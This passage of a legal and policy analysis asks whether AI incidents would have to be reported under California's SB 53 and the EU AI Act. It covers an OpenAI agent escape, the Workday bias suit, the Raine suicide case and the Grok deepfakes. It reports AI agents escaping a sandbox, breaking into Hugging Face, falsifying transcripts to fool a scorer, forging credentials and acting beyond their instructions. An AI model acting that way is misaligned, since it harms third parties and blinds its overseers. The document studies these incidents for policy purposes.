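| Loss of control | Agents acted outside their instructions for days | Any death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Falsified transcripts and forged credentials | Possibly the required link to catastrophic risk |

The break-in almost exactly matches the unsupervised cyberattack, one of the law's pathways to catastrophe. It fell outside the definition only because it did too little damage. Even if the agents had broken into a hundred companies, nobody would have had to report it, provided that the attacks injured nobody and the losses either stayed below $1 billion or did not come from a single incident.

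Few people would deny that OpenAI lost control of its agents. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, as saying the wiki episode was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost". OpenAI is more careful, calling the break-in a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents are now possible. Cal OES did not need to settle what SB 53 means by loss of control, because nobody was injured.

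A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for ordinary breaches, which are frequent and have little to do with AI, but it is a weaker reason for excluding this incident, because the company's own models carried out the attack.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have led to a different result, because it still covered loss of control that damaged property. A company whose servers were broken into and partly taken over could fairly claim such damage. Senator Wiener believes SB 1047 would also have covered the break-in. That is plausible, but SB 1047 required that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that this one did.

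The laws of New York and Illinois, which share California's definition, would not have helped either.

### The clause on deceiving the developer

The best argument that OpenAI had to report the break-in to California rests on the deception clause, which requires no injury. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the break-in might satisfy some parts of the clause, but that it was far from clear that it satisfied all of them.

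The clause does not apply to deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this exclusion too broadly, treating it as decisive because the agents were taking a safety test when they escaped. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, and the instructions allowed agents to use only the weakness they had been given. Arnold and Llerena also doubt the exclusion applies, since as far as they knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

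In July, it was hard to judge whether the agents had used "deceptive techniques" because nobody outside OpenAI knew if they had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues partly answered this a month later, when they found that at least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries. The agents had developed the falsification method over several days and shared it on the message board.

But the deception must also be aimed at subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents reasoned about tricking the automated scorer, never people. OpenAI could argue that this was cheating on an exam, since a scorer grades work and does not restrain anyone. However, security teams also read transcripts after something has gone wrong, and a false entry misleads them whatever the reason for it. OpenAI's argument is probably stronger, because the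 clause seems to require a purpose, and the falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious trials of the method.

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal services on 13 July. This fits the words of the clause better than the falsified transcripts do, because the purpose of a forged credential is to get past access controls by making a system treat its holder as someone else. Neither KQED nor Arnold and Llerena discuss the forgery, because they wrote before OpenAI published the timeline. A lawyer for OpenAI might answer that the legislature was thinking of models that lie to the people overseeing them, and that forging credentials is ordinary hacking.

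The last condition is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to meet. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its mistakes more dangerous, and that an incident with no injuries and limited financial loss falls far short of mass casualties.

OpenAI's behaviour afterwards suggests that it thought the risk had changed. It isolated the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. A company would be unlikely to take such expensive steps if it had learned nothing new about the danger. Still, the deception itself has to demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Hundreds of agents that can take over a company's servers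 in two days might well do $1 billion of damage to a bank or a payment network. A few false lines in a transcript don't demonstrate that kind of risk, but forged credentials that give agents control of an internal service come closer to doing so.

The facts known in July gave OpenAI a respectable case for not reporting. The findings that the company and the investigators published on 26 August weakened it. Snow had given Cal OES's view on 10 August, before those findings came out. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so evidence from a later investigation could in principle start the 15 days.

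This uncertainty supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the clause. A developer has to know whether a model was deceptive, and what that implies about catastrophe, before it knows whether it must report, even though the purpose of reporting is to find these things out. Three specialists spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 worth of AI to establish how much the agents had falsified, and few companies would do that just to learn whether they had a legal duty to report.

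A report to Cal OES might also have added little, because the state's form covers few details. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI voluntarily published much of this information in August, whereas a report under SB 53 would have been confidential.

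That confidentiality makes the duty hard for outsiders to judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Large developers also send Cal OES regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. One of these could have mentioned the research model, but it could easily have arrived after the attack was over.

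### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

Euractiv and several other outlets have established that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It is less clear which part of the EU definition required the report.

Nobody died or fell ill. Hugging Face is hardly critical infrastructure, and it locked the agents out. Its servers kept their value, so this was probably not serious harm to property. The rights clause comes closer to being met, because the agents took some private data. If that included personal data about people in the EU, somebody may have infringed data-protection law. But OpenAI described the data as limited, and no public account shows how much of it, if any, was personal.

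The Code of Practice is the more natural basis, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the deadline would have been 25 July. Because that category is in the Code, not the Act, OpenAI may have been keeping a voluntary promise more than obeying the statute. If so, the two jurisdictions differed mainly because European regulators had persuaded companies to accept a category that neither law contains in that form.

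Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI also filed a report on the wiki. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Regnier had confirmed OpenAI filed one but would not say when. The Brussels Times reported that Regnier, answering questions about the wiki on 7 September, said the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki.

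Both versions seem to come from the same occasion, since both cite Regnier's warning that incident reports are not a "tick-box" exercise. He may have been talking about the Hugging Face report when journalists thought he meant the wiki. Euractiv wrote later and compared the incidents one by one, which supports its version, but Reuters named the spokesman and the subject. Whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki remains unclear. There is no such doubt about RubyGems, because a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

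Euractiv concludes that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly. If so, its interpretation is probably legally correct. Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki are a nuisance to its owner, but they do not seriously harm property or infringe anyone's fundamental rights. The Next Web notes that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without measurable consequences. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required even the report that OpenAI did file.

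### Models that nobody outside the company can use

Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Article 55 applies to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the EU market. On a strict reading, a company does not have to report to the AI Office about a model it has not placed on that market, whatever the model does.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers consider OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests beyond the Act's reach for this reason. The exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI believed its test was sealed off.

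But the exemption protects research and testing, and breaking into another company's servers is arguably neither. A court could hold that the exemption covered what the agents did inside the test environment but not what they did after leaving it, though no court has considered the point.

The question may matter less in this case because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents it as the company's new flagship and is dated 9 July, the day before the agents found the Hugging Face credentials. Only a few agents ran on it, but they reproduced one of the attack methods and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. There is some doubt about whether the model was on the EU market. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the Commission declined to say which model versions are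 available there. OpenAI could also object that customers get the model with safeguards that the test had removed, but the duty in Article 55 concerns the model and makes no exception for how a company has configured it.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. About one in twenty of the agents did not run on the research model. If all of them had, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, but the duty to report it would have depended entirely on whether the Act covers unreleased models. It is odd that so small a share of the agents could make this difference to the duty to report.

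Such cases will probably become more common. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers have, and they think the gap between internal and public models may widen. California's law handles this better than the EU's because SB 53's reporting duty does not depend on a model's release. If an unreleased model escaped from a test and injured someone, the developer would have to report it in California but could dispute that duty in the EU.

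The Commission is acting as though the Act applies. According to Cornelißen, Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or recall a model in extreme cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin reports that the requests to providers of the most advanced models cover security (including whether a model can break out of its test environment), outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. On 9 October, the Commission convened its scientific panel of independent experts for a special meeting on loss of control.

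These requests partly make up for the reporting duty's narrow trigger. The AI Office can ask about an incident without showing that it was "serious", so it can ask about the wiki and RubyGems too. But it must first know that something happened, and it learned of those two episodes at least partly because outsiders had found them by chance. A company could also invoke the research exemption against a request, as it could against the reporting duty.

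### Proposals to widen the trigger

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that developers monitor their models for serious incidents, meaning behaviour that "could bypass" another organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

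OpenAI's proposal would plainly cover the Hugging Face incident, which had just happened, but not much else. The word "could" seems to include failed attempts, so the proposal would add one kind of near miss. It might cover RubyGems if the researchers are right about what the agents tried to do. It would not cover the wiki incident, because anyone could edit the site and the agents took nothing confidential. It also would not cover the theft of OpenAI's own model weights, since it applies only to attacks on others. The proposal would protect privacy when a model steals personal data by hacking, but it would not cover a model that discriminates against job applicants, because that bypasses no security controls.

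OpenAI's own reporting framework may be broader. The company promised one after confirming the wiki episode, and on 16 September it announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, along with further cases of misalignment, according to Euractiv. Such a framework centres on events that hurt nobody, which is an advantage over both laws. But OpenAI can change it at will, and nobody can fine the company for ignoring it. It is also a poor tool for finding discrimination. A hiring model that copies an employer's past prejudices is behaving as it was trained to, so engineers looking for unexpected behaviour could easily miss it.

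Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI. They want model theft and loss of control to be reportable even if nobody is harmed, along with the other events most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. Those could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure. All three OpenAI episodes would probably qualify. To limit the reporting burden, they suggest a short notice followed by a full report, or periodic reports for events that need no urgent response. An agency could adjust the list as it learned more. Their examples concern safety and security, and they do not propose adding breaches of fundamental rights.

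California's government has moved towards a similar position. Governor Newsom's office at first defended the existing law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". In September, Newsom issued an executive order convening experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted them and Cal OES, and published the recommendations in November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for AI companies, require independent testing, be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and "expand safety incident reporting".

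The announcement does not specify which events companies would have to report. It justifies the package by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so an escape that injures nobody is an obvious candidate for reporting. Nothing in it suggests a new duty to report discrimination or other rights infringements. It lists privacy, deepfakes and workers among the subjects that other California laws already cover, and the state has divided these subjects this way since SB 53. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

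On 16 November, California also sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). That allegation does not depend on whether the break-in was reportable. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal documents, so the state may learn far more than it would have from a report to Cal OES, though months later and at much greater cost.

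Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. By early December, members had proposed three major measures on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's trigger would still matter if one of them passed. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which describes the Hugging Face break-in well. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. In May, two months before the attack, neither SB 53 nor the EU Act would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the agents' message board, but an evaluator working there might have heard about it.

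## Discriminatory hiring, chatbot-linked deaths and sexualised images tested against each definition

The break-in at Hugging Face was at least the kind of event that SB 53 was meant to cover. Other people say AI has harmed them in ways that have little to do with hacking or loss of control: job applicants whom software may have screened out, the parents of a teenager who confided in a chatbot before his death, and people whose photographs strangers turned into sexual images. To compare how the laws treat these cases, this section assumes that SB 53, Article 73 and Article 55 were all fully in force and that each event happened in both California and the EU.

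### Job applicants and Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a Californian company whose software handles job applications for employers. He and the plaintiffs who joined him say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. They blame AI features that score and rank applications, and allege discrimination against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes the case as the first proposed class action to target AI screening software broadly.

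Nobody knows how many people Workday's software has harmed, if any. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argued that the court should refuse a class action because the proposed classes would include "millions of applicants" at hundreds of employers over six years. It also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

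No court has yet decided whether discrimination took place. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law and federal disability law to go ahead, including a claim that the software can weed out people through "proxy indicators" of illness, such as employment gaps. Workday calls the allegations false and says its technology looks only at qualifications. In November, it asked Lin to refuse class status and to break up the group bringing the age claim. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

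SB 53 would not require a report even if the plaintiffs proved all their claims. Workday is probably not a frontier developer, because nothing suggests that it has trained a model above the law's computing threshold. Even if it were, the case would meet none of the four clauses, however many applicants were unlawfully rejected, because it involves no stolen weights, physical injury, catastrophe or model deceiving its developer.

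Article 73 fits much better. Recruitment is one of the EU's high-risk uses. Workday says two different companies built the three features in dispute, but under the AI Act a company that sells a system under its own name is the provider, whoever built it. The Commission's proposed "large scale" requirement would also be met if the features had unlawfully excluded even a small share of those millions.

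Workday's main defence is that employers, not Workday, decide whom to reject. That defence would help it less under Article 73, which covers indirect harm. The European Commission would count it as indirect harm when an employer considers only the candidates a biased tool let through. The defence would be stronger if recruiters read every application and the software only suggested an order.

It is harder to tell whether the software changed anyone's chances. Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it does not show that the features are harmless. If an employer hires 2 of every 100 older applicants without the software and 1 of every 100 with it, the software has halved their chances, but almost all of them would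 report a rejection either way. Detecting the difference requires comparing success rates by age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data does not include it.

Workday says it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups. A judge ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the results of its bias tests, so the plaintiffs cannot see them, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An EU authority investigating a high-risk system could demand the provider's testing data, though a company might raise a similar objection there. A provider that expects such demands has a reason to run its bias tests through its lawyers.

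Workday would also have to judge whether the law was broken. The plaintiffs' age claim relies partly on disparate impact, the American term for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group, which an employer can sometimes justify. A lawsuit doesn't establish that the law was broken, so even after three years of litigation, Workday could tell an authority in good faith that it knew of no infringement. Article 73 would clearly apply if the plaintiffs won, and might apply much earlier if the company's own tests showed an unjustified gap between groups. On the public evidence so far, Workday would have a reasonable case for not reporting.

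Article 55 would matter only if one of the features ran on a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Workday's court filings, as Bot Mutiny describes them, give no sign that any of them did.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that he began using the chatbot for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. It also alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. His parents blame design choices in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, including its tendency to flatter users and its memory of personal details.

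OpenAI calls the death a tragedy but denies that ChatGPT caused it. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company also argued he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of service.

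The courts have since grouped the case with similar ones in San Francisco, where a judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). More families and users are suing. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents the Raines, had helped file about a dozen complaints against OpenAI before adding four in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

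#### Whether any SB 53 clause fits

A chatbot-linked death does not fit SB 53's clauses on stolen weights or on deceiving the developer. One death is also far below the threshold in the clause on catastrophic risk. The definition does cover a model that, without human oversight, does something that would be murder or assault if a person did it. But California treats encouraging or assisting a suicide as a separate crime, which SB 53 does not list.

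The remaining category is loss of control, for which one death is enough. Neither side's account supports calling this case a loss of control, although the term is undefined and a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had lost control of a model if it was supposed to steer a suicidal user towards help and instead drew him away from his family. The parents say ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", and base their claim of defective design on this. OpenAI says the chatbot repeatedly did what it should have done. If every harmful answer counted as a loss of control, the clause would cover almost any injury involving a frontier model, and the legislature would have had little need for the other clauses on injury.

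Outsiders also cannot be sure that GPT-4o passes the threshold in California's SB 53, because OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train the model. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not widen the duty to report, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. SB 53 would therefore very probably not require OpenAI to report a death that a family attributes to one of its models.

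#### Why only Article 55 is likely to apply

The EU definition of a serious incident includes a death that an AI system indirectly caused. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is usually not one. Raine's use of ChatGPT for homework does not make it high-risk, because the high-risk list covers education only for purposes such as admitting students, marking their work and watching for cheating in exams. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could be a medical device, but its maker would then report a death under the medical device rules instead.

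Whether Article 55 applies depends on the model, not what people use it for, and GPT-4o is more likely to pass the article's lower computing threshold. If OpenAI first learned of the death from the lawsuit the parents filed on 26 August 2025, the Code of Practice's ten-day deadline would have been 5 September.

OpenAI could dispute causation in such a report, as it does in court. The parents' evidence would only have to make the model's involvement a reasonable suspicion, which is much easier than proving that it caused the death. This is also why a lawsuit is more likely to trigger a report in Raine's case than in Workday's. Nobody disputes the death that OpenAI learned of from the parents' complaint, whereas the breach of the law alleged in Mobley's complaint against Workday is itself in dispute.

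The argument about misuse is weaker than it looks, because the Commission has proposed to exclude unforeseeable misuse only for high-risk systems. Even if the exclusion also covered ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen a distressed teenager confiding in the chatbot. But OpenAI says ChatGPT urged the teenager more than 100 times to seek help, which suggests the company had prepared for such conversations.

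A better argument for OpenAI is that there was no "incident", since the parents themselves insist that the software did not malfunction. But requiring a malfunction would also exclude discrimination by design, which the Commission evidently wants companies to report.

The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline, and that he had shown ChatGPT evidence of earlier attempts. If so, a serious injury could have been reportable before he died, depending on whether a company is "aware" of something that its software has flagged but no employee has read. If software flags count as awareness, providers would face hard decisions about very private conversations, and perhaps have a reason to monitor less. Otherwise, a company could hold detailed evidence of an injury for months without any deadline starting.

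### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. With a few words, users had it digitally undress children or put them in sexualised poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were created and circulated on X, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that the victims also included women, celebrities and politicians, and that users worked from ordinary photos posted online.

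The images affected several rights in the EU's Charter, including privacy, the protection of personal data, human dignity and the rights of children, but regulators acted mainly under laws about online platforms. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act in January 2026 and was still publishing updates on the case in October. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has.

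SB 53 would not require a report of the images. Unlike Workday, xAI is the sort of company the law targets, because it trains very large models. But the images killed nobody and caused no direct bodily injury, nobody stole the model's weights, and Grok did not deceive xAI. Thousands of children's likenesses were sexually abused, but the law does not list that harm at any scale.

Article 73 would not apply either, because making pictures is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. This is especially awkward because an EU ban on "nudification" tools began to apply in early December 2026. The EU treats prohibited tools more harshly than high-risk systems, but Article 73 requires reports only about high-risk systems. A company would therefore have to report a hiring tool that discriminates, but would have no duty under that article to report an image tool that broke the new ban.

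Article 55 is again the most likely basis for a report. Using someone's photograph to make a sexual image without consent can breach EU data-protection law, which exists partly to protect fundamental rights. The number of images would satisfy a "large scale" test if the Commission applied one to models. Any breach of the ban since it took effect would probably count as the same kind of infringement. xAI has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which would give it 15 days to report.

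X responded publicly at the start of January, when its Safety account threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. Even if users were to blame, xAI might still have to report, because the EU definition does not require the provider to have broken the law. The warning would also make it hard for xAI, which belongs to the same corporate group as X, to say that it was unaware of the problem.

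Chatbots often pass requests for pictures to a separate image model, which may be far smaller than the chatbot's language model. If Grok worked this way, xAI could argue that the image model caused the harm and does not meet the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office could reply that the language model was also involved because it passed on the request. The AI Office would probably have the better argument, since the Code requires only involvement, but the answer should not depend on how a company divides its product into models.

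A report would have been less useful here than in a hiring case, where it might be the first sign of harm. The images were public, and journalists and campaigners had found them without xAI's help. A regulator would mainly have learned which safeguards had failed and what xAI had known before users began posting the images.

### Which laws would require a report

| Case | SB 53 | Article 73 | Article 55 |
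|---|---|---|---|
| Workday, if the allegations are true | No. Discrimination is not a listed harm, and Workday is probably not a frontier developer | Yes, once Workday knows of a large-scale infringement | Only if a covered model was involved |
| Raine | Almost certainly not. He died, but not by a listed route | No. A general chatbot is not usually high-risk | Probably, on a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved |
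| Grok | No. The images caused no death or direct bodily injury | No. Image-making is not a high-risk use | Probably, as a rights infringement |

SB 53 would not cover any of the three cases. Its defenders can fairly say that it was never meant to, and that an emergency-services agency would have little idea how to handle a report of biased hiring. The EU's rights-based definition covers all three kinds of harm, but Article 73 would require a report only in the hiring case because it applies only to listed high-risk uses. Article 55 would probably cover the other two, but only because OpenAI and xAI build some of the world's largest models.

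Neither EU duty would therefore cover harm from a small model in an unlisted use. If a start-up runs a companion chatbot on its own small model and a user dies after similar conversations, neither article requires a report. The same applies to a small app that only makes fake nude images from photographs of people. The grief and humiliation would be just as great, and a start-up may well have weaker safeguards than OpenAI.

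### Other ways American officials learn of these harms

California has a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which it adopted a few weeks after SB 53. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. From July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report has to contain three things:

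- how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year;
- its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts among users;
- its procedures for preventing the chatbot from engaging with users about suicide.

The office must publish data from these reports, so the public will see more of them than of reports under SB 53. SB 243 also has no computing threshold, so it covers the start-up that both EU duties would miss. But the law requires operators to report yearly totals rather than individual incidents. If an operator referred a user to a crisis service 100 times and the user then died, the total would include the 100 referrals but not the death. The total will also be difficult to interpret, because a high number could mean that many users are in distress, that the software is good at detecting distress, or that it offers a helpline whenever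 somebody mentions feeling sad.

An older federal law covers some of the Grok images. It requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. The law is meant to help the police find offenders and victims. It does not require a company to explain why its model produced the images or cover sexualised images of adults.

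States can also sue. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harms that include encouraging suicide, feeding delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and collecting children's data. Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits also cite the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Consumer-protection law does not depend on SB 53's definition, so the attorneys general could include harm to individual users and the behaviour of escaped agents in one complaint. However, a lawsuit usually follows harm that somebody has already noticed.

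Colorado came closest to an American version of the EU's duty to report discrimination. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to tell the attorney general about algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Developers had 90 days after discovering a risk of discrimination to disclose it to the attorney general and the businesses using their systems, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

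That would have suited a case like Workday's. A developer whose tests revealed a risk would have had to disclose it before anyone proved that a particular employer had broken the law, whereas Article 73 requires an actual infringement. The developer would also have had to warn its customers, who could then have checked their own hiring. Ninety days is slow compared with the EU's 15, but it is a more realistic deadline for working out whether a statistical gap is meaningful.

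The duty never took effect. Critics said the Act's obligations would stifle innovation, and xAI sued to block it, arguing that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reports. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to start on 30 June, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law removes the duty to notify the attorney general and every reference to algorithmic discrimination. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

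Under the replacement, the information goes to the person affected instead. An employer that uses software to materially influence a hiring decision must tell applicants beforehand. If it turns someone down, it must explain the software's part in the decision and offer a meaningful human review (DLA Piper, 2026). This could help an applicant whom the software misjudged. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, but will learn of a pattern across thousands of applicants only by investigating or by receiving enough complaints.

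## What AI incident databases show about actual harms

The break-in at Hugging Face, the Raine case and the Grok images were all famous, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind of harm occurs. Governments can't yet provide figures, because California's annual summaries and reports under Article 73 have not begun. For now, the best record is public incident databases, which volunteers, researchers and software compile mostly from news reports. Very few entries would meet SB 53's definition, and many more would meet the EU's. But the databases contain only what somebody noticed and published, which is a serious limit for both kinds of harm. They can miss discrimination by software because it is hard to notice, and they have no entries for catastrophes that have never happened.

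### How the four main collections work

| Collection | What it counts | How an entry gets in | Who classifies it | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms | Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it | Editors, with outside researchers adding labels | At least 1,600 incidents |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | Incidents and, separately, hazards | Software searches the news | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
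| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies | Curators choose from public sources and submissions | Curators | At least 1,478 entries |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database's incidents | The tracker takes them from that database | A language model | 1,600 incidents |

The AI Incident Database depends on a small number of people. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors submit articles about incidents that they happen to come across. Harms that have not happened yet go into a separate category, "issues", and an event that closely resembles an earlier one can count as a "variant" of it, as *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains.

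AIM relies on software instead. A news-intelligence platform groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. The AIAAIC Repository covers the widest range of subjects because it also includes ordinary algorithms, automation and public controversies. Its size in the table comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), and the repository has probably grown since. The MIT tracker collects no reports of its own. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented it as a proof of concept for sorting the AI Incident Database's reports with a language model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the tracker's current total.

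The collections are growing quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. AIM reached a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. Its six-month average was 326 a month, almost as many as the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025.

Adding these totals would count many events twice. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and AIM. They removed AIM reports in which AI had not contributed to actual harm, and grouped records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from AIM. The two hand-curated databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, therefore lack about two-thirds of the merged incidents.

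### Types of harm in the entries

The MIT tracker mainly classifies incidents by the MIT domain taxonomy, which has seven domains of risk and 24 subdomains. In an older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, with about 1,200 entries, the largest domain was malicious actors, with 35% of entries, followed by system safety, failures and limitations, with 22%. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious incidents, or about 27% of all entries. Malicious actors accounted for 57% of incidents in 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

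The other five domains share the remaining 43%: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Discrimination and toxicity is the largest of the five, so its share should be between 9% (an equal fifth of the remainder) and 22% (the share of the next-larger domain). The share for discrimination alone is lower, because the domain also includes exposure to violent, sexual or hateful content.

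Allmendinger and colleagues applied the same taxonomy to their much larger merged set of incidents and found a broadly similar pattern, with 43% in the malicious domain and 13% in system safety.

The taxonomy understates harm to rights because it puts deliberate misuse in the malicious domain, regardless of how the victim was harmed. Allmendinger and colleagues' coding rules group an intimate deepfake of a particular person with fraud and targeted manipulation. The Grok images would probably go there too, although the harm was to privacy and dignity. A count of rights harms that included only the discrimination and privacy domains would miss them.

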